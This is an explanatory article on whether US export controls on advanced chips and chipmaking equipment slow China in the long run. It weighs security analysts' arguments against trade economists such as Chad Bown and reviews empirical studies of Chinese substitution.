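# Do Chip Export Controls Work in the Long Run? What Economists and Trade Scholars Say

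## What do chip export controls restrict, and why do security analysts expect them to work?

An export control forbids selling a product or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2019 the United States has used them to keep China from getting advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants the licences. Supporters, many of them national-security analysts, expect the controls to preserve an American lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and in the weapons that will depend on it. Many economists and trade scholars expect the effect to fade as China builds substitutes.

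### How an advanced chip comes about

A designer such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei in China lays out billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, then sends the layout to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other firms. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) runs the most advanced foundries, and China's leading foundry company is SMIC, which is partly state-owned. The foundry builds the circuit on a silicon wafer layer by layer. One machine deposits a film of material, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with light, and others etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. For an AI chip, a packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to avoid delaying its calculations.

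Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and each costs over $100 million. Older deep ultraviolet machines can produce some of the finer patterns by printing one layer in several passes, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that they can cut a buyer off, and the narrowest is EUV lithography. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, adds high-bandwidth memory and advanced design software, arguing that China cannot yet reliably produce either. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House committee, McGuire (2025) argues that chipmaking equipment is the most decisive leverage the United States has in the whole technology competition, because nobody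 can make advanced chips without American and allied machines. The United States relies on allies for part of this leverage because it does not control EUV lithography itself.

### The controls since 2018

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) dates the current US export control campaign to 2018, when US officials began urging the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to SMIC. The first machine would otherwise have arrived in 2019.

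In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to. Huawei could still have its chips made in Taiwan. A year later Commerce blocked most of that production with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. TSMC, like nearly every foundry, uses American machines, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders.

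The rules of 7 October 2022 targeted China as a whole rather than one company. They restricted its access to AI chips above a performance threshold and to equipment for making advanced chips, and they barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". Press coverage of the rules was triumphant. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Cold War precedents, quotes claims that they had "hobbled" China's chip industry and that earlier sanctions had "kneecapped" Huawei.

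But Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could have filled the gap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that the controls needed both governments to join, and the trade economist Chad Bown insists on the same condition. Both governments introduced controls during 2023. Washington tightened its rules in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed slower chips to stay under the threshold, and again in December 2024. The Entity List also grew quickly. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a security think tank, counts an average of 10 Chinese companies added per year from 2014 to 2018, and 264 in 2024.

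US policy became harder to interpret under the second Trump administration. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second most powerful class of AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. The following month, BIS began to consider licences case by case. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the softer policy to Beijing's restrictions on rare earths and warns that Washington may be giving up a long-term advantage for short-term calm. A September 2025 rule extended the controls to subsidiaries of listed companies, but a truce suspended it within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

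BIS tightened the controls again in November 2026. The existing controls applied to the hardware, so a Chinese firm that could not import a chip could rent time on one in a data centre in Southeast Asia. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, addresses this "remote access" (BIS 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small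 cluster by current standards. The rule also covers other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company.

### Four meanings of "working"

An export control can keep a buyer from ever getting a product, or it can delay a rival and raise its costs. It can also preserve a relative lead, which depends on how fast the leader moves as well as how far the rival falls behind. Finally, it can provide leverage in a negotiation. People who disagree about whether chip controls work are often judging them against different goals.

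Officials have mostly talked about preserving America's technological lead. A Hoover Institution study cites the Bucy Report, which a Pentagon task force wrote in 1976, when the United States and its allies jointly limited exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The task force wanted to protect American lead time and did not expect to stop Soviet progress. Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF applies the same test in Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). He argues that the controls were never meant just to make individual chips harder to get, so catching a smuggler proves little about whether they work. FDD sets a lower bar, saying that the controls exist to slow and degrade Chinese progress. By that standard, they succeed even if China builds a good model, provided it comes late and costs too much to run.

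The export control on EUV machines has worked as denial, since ASML has not sold one to China. Yet by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier, SMIC was using older machines to make and sell 7-nanometre chips, a few generations behind the best. Gregory Allen of CSIS, whose findings ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025) reports, adds that SMIC's output of such chips stayed in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, though it had planned for hundreds of thousands. The control therefore did delay China, but more in volume than in know-how. It had no clear effect on the quality of Chinese AI models, which AI Frontiers found in mid-2025 scored about as well as American ones on standard tests.

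Leverage conflicts with the other three because a government can use it only by lifting the control. In 2025 Washington cut off China's access to EDA software during a trade dispute, then restored it within weeks in a deal under which China resumed licensing rare earths. The bargaining succeeded, but CSIS reports that Beijing had meanwhile shifted funding to Chinese EDA companies and that its sense of urgency continued after the ban ended.

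### The security case, premise by premise

The case for the controls rests on three claims. Someone can accept any two of them and still reject the policy.

**Advanced AI needs compute**, the processing power developers use to train models, run experiments that improve the next model, and serve users. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that compute is becoming more important to AI progress as AI systems take over research work. A country with more chips can then run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and deploy more AI workers in its economy or military.

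The standard objection is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model of January 2025 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a reported training cost of $5–6 million, excluding research and staff. The engineering was still impressive. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip slowed down for the Chinese market, and assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each one to managing traffic between chips. Such efficiency probably doesn't defeat the premise, since a company with ten times the chips can adopt the same techniques. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the chip bans were the problem, never money. After R1 came out, the company had to ration access to it, presumably for lack of chips to run it on. But AI Frontiers cites press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, many of them in badly run state-backed data centres. Bad management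 wasted some chips while firms that could use them went short.

**China cannot soon make enough AI chips of its own.** *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and fall to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are better and its output is growing too.

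CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. This can be reconciled with the previous point, because half of a market that the controls have shrunk may still be very little compute by American standards. That share does, however, give Chinese chipmakers customers and practice.

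China also obtains advanced chips that it doesn't make. A shell company obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from TSMC before the scheme ended in 2024. In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. FDD replies that smuggled chips arrive in small mixed batches, at a markup and without support, which makes them hard to assemble into a big training cluster. That may be true, but the estimated total is still large.

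**A lead of a few years may be decisive.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes planners who want to restrict China's compute, expand America's, and be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. On this view, the first country to get there wins something like a hundred-year dynasty. People usually expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and a small head start compounds. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds judge that full recursive self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near. For them, the central open question is whether it would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or unfold gradually.

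They also identify a newer strand of the argument, which they associate with the AI company Anthropic. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough to call for speed limits at home, the United States can accept those limits only if something slows China as well. Export controls would do that, giving the United States time to be cautious. Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the American lead that matters is in compute, where the United States has about nine times as much as China, rather than the few months by which its models are ahead.

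The argument depends more on this premise than on the other two, but it has the least evidence, since nobody has yet seen a country turn an AI lead into lasting dominance. Even without this premise, there is a more modest case for the controls, because making the Chinese military's AI slower to develop and more expensive has some value to American planners.

### Why the date matters

The International Center for Law and Economics takes no side on the policy and attributes the disagreement to different forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, so he favours strict controls. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks controls on finished chips mostly help create a Chinese competitor, which is a serious drawback if the big breakthroughs are ten years off.

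Whether the controls work can depend on when transformative AI, meaning AI that remakes economies and armies, arrives. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that China would take fifteen years to supply itself with top-class chips without controls, but that the controls spur it to do so in ten. If transformative AI arrives in year three, the controls will have deprived China of compute when it mattered. If it arrives in year twelve, the controls will have backfired, because China will already have its own chip industry. Without them, it would still be buying from Nvidia, and Washington could still cut it off.

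The reversal depends entirely on those five years of acceleration. Without them, a late date would still make the controls expensive, but the controls would not backfire. Defenders of the policy therefore argue that the Chinese effort came first. FDD points to the national chip fund of 2014 and the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015. Those dates show that the ambition is old, but not that the pace stayed the same. CSIS believes the pace quickened, because the controls brought into line Chinese companies and institutes that had been half-hearted about replacing American technology. Researchers have tried to measure the change by studying Chinese firms.

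Thompson would sell China chips but not the machines that make them, because chip sales to Chinese firms take orders away from Huawei, while selling machines to SMIC helps build a rival. FDD doubts that selling chips would work, since it expects Beijing to stockpile them and keep developing domestic substitutes anyway.

There is also an underappreciated security argument against the controls. While China depends on TSMC, a war over Taiwan would wreck its own chip supply. Cutting China off weakens that reason for restraint while the American economy still needs Taiwan's factories.

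### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Goujon and Reynolds compare two US policies by the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms. Under a transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese customers rent American chips through the big US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it blocks remote access and smuggling and revokes the H200 licences. Goujon and Reynolds calculate the ratio for each policy under both slow and fast growth in China's own chip output.

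| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese growth | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement produces the largest gap in every column of the table. In 2027 it does so by a wide margin however much Chinese factories produce, which suits anyone who expects the decisive moment soon. By 2030 the growth of Chinese output matters as much as American policy. Under strict enforcement, the gap is then either 17x or 5x, depending on that growth.

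Reading down a column, however, assumes that Chinese output grows at the same rate under either policy, which the sceptics deny. These headline results treat that growth rate as a separate assumption rather than deriving it from the policy. If the sceptics are right, strict enforcement leads to fast Chinese growth, while continued access to American chips keeps growth slow. The relevant comparison is then along the diagonal, 5x against 5x, and enforcement has gained nothing by 2030. If Chinese growth is slow either way, enforcement more than triples the gap. Almost all of the dispute between the two camps is about where the effect of enforcement falls between these two results.

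Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely fail to commit fully to either policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting. It expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance in the meantime.

### Economists for, security analysts against

The controls have supporters among economists as well as security analysts. Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wants them tighter. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Audrye Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China to exploit. A week earlier, the institute published a piece titled "You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab", which criticizes the idea that selling chips to China will keep it dependent.

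In April 2026, Charles Wessner, who writes for CSIS, told a House subcommittee in *Computing Power and Competition* (Wessner 2026) that controls remain an important tool but cannot be the sole pillar of American chip strategy, and that in some cases they may speed up the search for alternatives. He pointed to substantial Chinese progress in chipmaking equipment and materials, the stage that McGuire calls decisive. By September, he argued more bluntly in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so Washington should pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home.

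Scissors and Wessner disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Scissors objects to loopholes in the controls, while Wessner questions how much even well-enforced controls can achieve over time. Closing every loophole Scissors lists would not address Wessner's doubt.

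## What does Chad Bown argue, and how has his view changed?

Chad Bown is a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, and was chief economist of the US State Department from January 2024 to January 2025. He begins his argument by conceding that an export control can be exactly the right policy, though people tend to count him among the skeptics of chip controls.

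### The 2020 argument

In *Export Controls*, Bown (2020) imagines chipmaking equipment that does no harm when Americans make and use it, but does harm when it is sold abroad. The harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the sale, as pollution does. Economists usually advise acting at the source of an externality, which here is the export. Restricting exports is therefore what they call the first-best policy, and if the harm is large enough, the right restriction is a total ban. Bown does not judge whether any particular technology fits this description, but he warns that the government has limited resources for enforcement and that "if everything is about national security, nothing is about national security".

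An export control fails if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. In early 2020, the Trump administration considered stopping General Electric from selling engines for Chinese civil aircraft. Unless Britain also stopped Rolls-Royce, China would still get its engines and General Electric would lose the orders.

His longer example is TSMC. Washington was also considering using the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, which would make TSMC choose between Huawei and its American machines. If it kept Huawei, it would have to buy its machines in Japan, South Korea or elsewhere. Bown called the rule a bet that TSMC would give up Huawei. He thought the outcome depended on how good the substitute machines were and on whether other governments restricted them too. Washington applied the rule in May 2020 and TSMC gave up Huawei, three years before Japan introduced its own controls. So a unilateral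 control can work, at least for a while, when the supplier it threatens has no good alternative.

The chip industry feared a downward spiral if Washington lost such a bet. American companies pay for research out of sales, so if they lose Chinese customers, they can afford less research, their next products are weaker, and they lose more customers. Bown takes this argument, and an estimate of tens of billions of dollars in lost annual revenue, from a Boston Consulting Group study commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members wanted to keep selling to China. They did depend on those sales, though. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, calculate that China provided roughly 30% of chip sales at Intel, Broadcom and Nvidia, and half or more at Texas Instruments and Qualcomm.

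In a more recent model of this loop, the think tank ITIF (2025) estimates that if the United States and China stopped trading chips altogether, American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, and the industry's research spending would fall by about 24%. Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion of those sales, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain $62 billion between them. Joint controls could keep those rivals from gaining the sales, but American firms would still lose them.

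Actual controls are much narrower than a complete break, and the loop only runs if sales lost in China reduce a company's total revenue. In a Hudson Institute piece that argues for restricting chip exports, Sobolik (2026) observes that the controls do not seem to be materially harming Nvidia, whose chief executive was boasting in February of exponential growth in demand. That is a good reply for Nvidia during an AI boom, but it offers little evidence about toolmakers or about what happens when the boom ends.

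### Why allies might not trust Washington

Export controls can also shift profits between allies. In Bown's model, the United States supplies so much of the world's chipmaking equipment that restricting exports raises the price abroad and lowers it at home, so TSMC pays more for machines and American chipmakers pay less. Even if the equipment posed no security threat, a government that cares more about chipmakers than toolmakers might restrict exports, although American toolmakers would lose more than American chipmakers gained.

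Learning by doing increases the temptation, because chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience. Bown and Wang cite a study of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 in which unit costs fell by 20% every time cumulative output doubled. If the control moves production from TSMC to American factories, American costs fall and Taiwanese costs rise.

An ally cannot easily tell this kind of policy from a genuine security measure, since Washington may be unable to reveal the intelligence behind it. The first Trump administration also put tariffs on steel from allied countries in the name of national security. Bown thinks this made other governments rightly suspicious just when Washington needed their help.

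Bown notes in a footnote to the paper that a large exporting country can gain from a small export tax because it raises revenue, which a ban does not. The US Constitution forbids export taxes. Yet in 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips in China, as Miller reports in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*. In Bown's terms, this arrangement is closer to a tax than to a security control, and it gives the government a financial reason to allow sales that the first-best argument might justify stopping.

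Bown gave only a short passage to the claim that sceptics now make most often, that controls speed up China's own industry. In 2018 the Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and Trump soon had the order lifted as part of his negotiations with Xi Jinping. The Huawei listing followed a year later. Bown wrote that these actions and threats "may have" pushed Beijing towards a more aggressive industrial policy, perhaps with more state support for chips, but he did not estimate the effect. The mechanism is easy to see in ZTE's case, because the order warned Beijing that its companies could lose their supplies, and ZTE could buy what it needed again once the order was lifted.

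### What the 2018 Act says about acting alone

Bown presents the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as if it required the Bureau of Industry and Security to ensure that other countries adopt any new US control. On his reading, Washington should drop the control if they have not done so within three years.

The Act's text, which Bown quotes in his footnotes, is weaker than his paraphrase. He writes that unilateral controls on widely available goods would be "ineffective", but Congress wrote that they "generally are less effective". The Act requires the Secretary of State to propose newly identified technologies to the relevant multilateral body. If that body has not listed a technology three years after the proposal, the controls do not lapse automatically. The head of the responsible agency may decide whether security reasons "warrant the continuation of unilateral export controls".

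The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in the 1990s as the main multilateral export control body, is also a poor place to seek cooperation on controls, because it decides by unanimous consent and Russia is a member. Bown foresaw in 2020 that any control aimed at China would need separate deals with the other supplier countries.

### The 2023 objection, and what the allies did next

The United States imposed its October 2022 chip controls alone. Three months later, Bown (2023) warned in *The Return of Export Controls* that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could take over the sales that American firms had given up. The controls would then hurt American companies without protecting anyone. He also called extending US rules to foreign companies "unsustainable" in an alliance with democracies, because their leaders have to convince their own voters that the controls serve their security.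 He concluded from the Cold War record, including the Toshiba-Kongsberg scandal over submarine propellers, that allies who are not convinced will enforce the rules badly.

When he wrote this, an agreement with the Dutch and Japanese was still "elusive". Both governments introduced controls later that year, after negotiations of the kind he had recommended. This met most of his objection on equipment. Bown and Wang count five dominant toolmakers, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, so three governments, far fewer than CoCom needed, could close most of the gap.

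The agreement left two problems. First, the Dutch and Japanese governments have to keep bearing the cost, and Bown's point about voters applies every year, not just at the signing. Second, the agreement did nothing about domestic substitution. A test of foreign availability measures what other countries will sell to China, not what Chinese firms could make for themselves. If anything, closing off the Dutch and Japanese suppliers gave those firms a stronger reason to develop substitutes.

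The essay is more favourable to the controls than its warnings suggest. Bown called Biden's approach "at least coherent", whereas under Trump the Commerce Department had restricted sales of chips and equipment while the trade representative was telling Beijing to buy more of both. He also offered a partial answer to the concern that lost sales would leave less money for research. The United States, Japan and Europe were subsidising new chip factories, and equipment sales to those factories would replace some of the sales lost in China.

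### From trade rules to trade war

The paper with Dan Wang, a China specialist then at Yale Law School, came out while Bown was at the State Department. Bown and Wang call China's record in chips "decidedly mixed". China led in no part of the supply chain, although it was competitive in assembly and packaging and made older chips in great volume. They explain this by a late start, small scale and a shortage of experienced staff, and only then mention export controls, which "may hobble" China's progress. This cautious verdict leans toward the policy's supporters. They add that Trump's controls led Chinese buyers to hoard chips, which contributed to the 2021 shortage that idled American car plants, an effect both camps tend to overlook.

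By 2025 Bown was writing about export restrictions as a general danger. In *How export restrictions threaten economic security*, Bown (2025) argues that the worldwide turn to industrial policy and tariffs is partly driven by fear that a foreign government will cut off essential goods. Countries respond by trying to move supply chains and keep them in their new places. China's response to the chip controls fits the general pattern he describes well. He adds that countries that want to cooperate on economic security must also promise to limit export restrictions against each other.

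Meanwhile, China had become much better at using such restrictions itself. Soumaya Keynes, a *Financial Times* columnist and Bown's co-author on the 2026 book *How to Win a Trade War*, explains in EconoFact's podcast about the book, *How to Win a Trade War* (2026), that Beijing learned from the first Trump trade war that it needed something stronger than tariffs. It built the bureaucracy to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates, and it used that power in 2025. Al Majalla's commentary *There's no need to fear China's economy* describes how Washington then backed down from its most severe tariff threats, and suggests that it might have to give up some technology controls as well. Bown points to simple chips as a second source of leverage. In 2025, a cut-off of supplies from the chipmaker Nexperia nearly stopped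 car production around the world.

So the United States must now expect China to retaliate if it tightens chip controls. Rare earths also give economists a second example of the behaviour they predict for chips, in which a country facing restrictions works to reduce its dependence. Keynes told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The definitive guide to trade wars just dropped*, that the United States was working "extremely energetically" to escape China's hold. Each country is trying to reduce the other's leverage, and when either uses its leverage, it encourages the other to continue.

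Bown (2026), in *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war*, proposes that the United States and China exchange reductions in their dominance of key sectors, which would limit the risk of escalation and save both countries unnecessary costs. The model is GATT, the postwar trade agreement under which countries exchanged tariff cuts, each opening its market in return for access to others. Washington would in effect get concessions for giving up a position that it expects to lose some of anyway. An analyst who believes that a few years' lead in AI is decisive would think no concession was enough.

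Bown does not seem to expect a grand bargain. In a *New York Times* article quoted in the review *Trade War Games*, he and Keynes suggest giving up on permanent détente for now and resetting expectations at least once a year.

The same review quotes the book's warning not to expect "an ideological defense of free trade". Reason (2026) highlights the book's definition of a trade war's winner, which may be just "the team that loses less than a rival". Bown used a different test in 2020, when he treated the damage to American companies as a reason to doubt a control that other countries had not joined. On the book's definition, a control that damages both sides could still count as a success if China loses more.

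### Nvidia's argument, and some dismantled phones

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said they had spurred China into action (Fortune, 2025). The alternative is to keep selling chips to China so that it stays dependent on them. Keynes summarised the reasoning in an interview with The Wire China. China has many engineers, and when they build on Nvidia's products they report problems, which helps Nvidia improve them. If Nvidia leaves, Chinese competitors get that free labour and may eventually overtake it.

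Bown gave EconoFact some evidence relevant to this, which he called anecdotal, while discussing whether private Chinese firms obey the state. It comes from TechInsights, a company that takes products apart to see whose components are inside. Huawei, which cannot buy Western chips, basically uses Chinese ones in its phones. Oppo and Vivo, two Chinese phone makers that can still buy abroad, use mostly Western technology, even though their government is "pleading" with them to buy Chinese. Bown said they were "voting with their feet".

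This evidence supports Huang's case more than one might expect from Bown. The companies that could still buy Western chips kept doing so despite political pressure to stop, while Huawei, which could not, became a customer for Chinese chipmakers. But Huawei was designing its own chips before the controls, so it was already the most likely of the three to switch. Phones are also a different market from AI data centres, where Beijing has more influence over what buyers choose. And the contents of Oppo's phones suggest that Chinese chips were still not good enough for a company competing abroad, which supports the case for the controls.

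Keynes's comments on American industrial policy suggest another argument against controls on finished chips. She told Lichtenberg that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, paid Intel to make chips without making anyone buy them, whereas China had deliberately created demand for its electric cars as well as supply. By the same reasoning, an export control helps Chinese chipmakers a great deal, because it gives them customers who can't buy elsewhere.

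The Chinese government, however, does not want to be dependent. Miller reports that when the US government allowed sales of the H20 in 2025, Chinese regulators began investigating Nvidia's chips for "loopholes and back doors". Selling chips to China may keep individual Chinese firms buying them for years without changing what their government is trying to build.

Keynes supports the controls. She told The Wire China that her position had changed during her research because Huang's arguments were "pretty powerful", but that they did not justify unrestricted sales. Compute is scarce now, and the controls make it scarcer for China. Critics say the unintended consequences outweigh this benefit, but she had seen no evidence that they were that large. Her position is reasonable, though a lack of evidence for large side effects is weaker support than evidence that they are small. She also thinks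 the real argument is over how advanced a chip has to be before Washington restricts it, since even Huang would probably accept limits on the most advanced chips.

### How much of a sceptic is he?

The Wire China asked Bown and Keynes whether they were in Huang's camp or the national-security camp, and only Keynes answered. Bown gives no verdict on chip controls in his 2026 interview with the economist Paul Krugman either, which is also titled *How to Win a Trade War*, so her answer can't be attributed to him.

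Bown has explained why he changed his mind on trade. In 2015 China set targets for dominating important industries, and Xi later announced a strategy of making other countries depend on China while China depended on nobody. Bown admits that he did not see the targets' significance in 2015. He now believes that a trading system needs countries to accept that they depend on each other, and that China does not. He told The Wire China that there was "absolutely justification to fight a trade war with China".

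On some questions Bown is more hawkish than his co-author, Keynes, who told Krugman that Bown was "much more in favor of banning things". He has defended the American ban on Chinese cars that connect to the internet. Because that ban restricts imports, his support for it shows how much trade he would give up for security, but not whether he thinks denying technology to a rival works. His account of China's policy on battery technology is better evidence of that. European governments would like Chinese companies to build cars in Europe and teach local firms how to do it. But Beijing controls exports of the technology by requiring a licence, which stops Chinese battery makers from striking their own deals. Bown describes this as a real obstacle for Europe.

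Bown can therefore fairly be called a sceptic of controls that the United States imposes alone, or that it justifies on security grounds when the motive is commercial, but not of export controls in general. He has raised the possibility that they speed up the development of Chinese industry, but his main objections are about allies, and those have hardly changed. In December 2018 he published an article called "Why the U.S. Needs Allies in a Trade War Against China". In 2026 he told Krugman that any time Europe, Canada, Japan or South Korea spends dealing with American tariffs is time it cannot spend moving supply chains out of China.

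## Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

A Chinese company has little reason to develop an etching machine while Chinese chipmakers can buy a better American one. An export control makes the research more profitable, because a working substitute no longer has to compete with the import. It also gives local suppliers guaranteed customers, even while their machines are still bad.

A company will invest in developing a substitute if the profit from a working one, multiplied by the chance of getting it to work, exceeds the cost of the research. Export controls raise that profit, but they can also lower the chance of success and make the research more expensive, because researchers also lose foreign tools, components and expertise.

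The substitution hypothesis has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that controls make Chinese firms put more effort into replacing foreign technology, as measured by research budgets, patents and orders for local suppliers. The strong form is that China reaches the technological frontier sooner than it would have without the controls, which requires the extra effort to more than offset the losses they cause. The policy would backfire only if the strong form were true, but nearly all the evidence concerns the weak form.

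### The 2007 controls on dual-use goods

The best evidence comes from an older, broader control. In June 2007 BIS began requiring a licence for certain dual-use exports to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. Many American exporters could not work out which Chinese companies had military ties, so they avoided these sales altogether.

BIS's draft list had covered 77 product categories, but after public comments it dropped 18 of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped goods to build a comparison group. They linked Chinese customs records to research spending and patent applications at about 10,000 manufacturers between 2000 and 2013. Firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007 counted as affected. Firms that had imported only dropped goods served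 as the comparison. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at affected firms after 2007) − (change at comparison firms after 2007)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national research subsidy, cancels out. Liu and colleagues also adjusted for local conditions in each county and year, and for each firm's earlier growth and patenting.

| Outcome at affected firms | Change relative to comparison firms |
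|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Suppliers in other countries did not fully replace American ones, since total imports also fell. Liu and colleagues estimated imports from other countries, such as Japan and those in Europe, separately and found no rise in value. Total imports fell by less than imports from the United States (55.4% compared with 89.5%) because the firms had already been buying a lot elsewhere. In an average year before 2007, 46% of firms imported such goods from outside the United States and 27% from the United States.

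Both import figures are probably too large. Affected firms had by definition imported controlled goods before 2007, and comparison firms had not, so ordinary turnover in what firms buy would look like an effect of the rule. The same bias could hide a modest rise in purchases from third countries. The innovation results do not have this problem, because firms' research did not determine which group they were in.

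The evidence that affected firms patented more is stronger than the evidence that they spent more on research. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a closely similar one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, but patents and inventors still increased clearly. Granted patents also increased, which makes it less likely that the firms were merely copying foreign designs. The firms patented more in unrelated fields too, so much of the response was probably adaptation, such as redesigning a product to avoid the missing part.

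For chips, the firms that matter most are the domestic suppliers that would have to replace foreign ones. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, related patent applications rose by 361%, but from a tiny base. The increase amounts to about one extra application a year for every fourteen suppliers. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available, so companies that had tried and failed to develop a substitute by then may be missing. They also leave open whether the patenting led to lasting technological gains.

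### What happens to listed companies

Companies on the Entity List lose a lot of money that could have funded research. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) of MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, compared 149 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not, using data from 2012 to 2024. Over five years, being on the list reduced revenue by an average of 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

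Albertson and colleagues found no measurable effect on solvency. However, their sample included only firms that kept reporting accounts for at least three years after their listing, so it can't be used to count how many failed. Listed companies may also move business to new affiliates that the data don't cover, in which case the true losses are smaller than measured.

Albertson and colleagues cite several studies that found more patenting or higher research intensity at listed firms, though they did not measure innovation themselves. Research intensity is research spending divided by revenue, so it rises when revenue falls, even if the research budget stays flat. Patent counts are better evidence. A firm can patent more even as it shrinks, and the national industry may not shrink with it, because an unlisted Chinese competitor may take the lost business.

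The average listed firm in the sample had about 640 employees, so these results don't transfer easily to Huawei or SMIC, which are far larger and have direct state support.

### Who got the orders

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. After BIS listed one of their customers, American suppliers also pulled back from unlisted Chinese firms, ending 50–75% more relationships with them and forming 60–68% fewer new ones. Some of those firms presumably had to look for local suppliers too, so a listing can create guaranteed customers for Chinese suppliers well beyond the listed firms.

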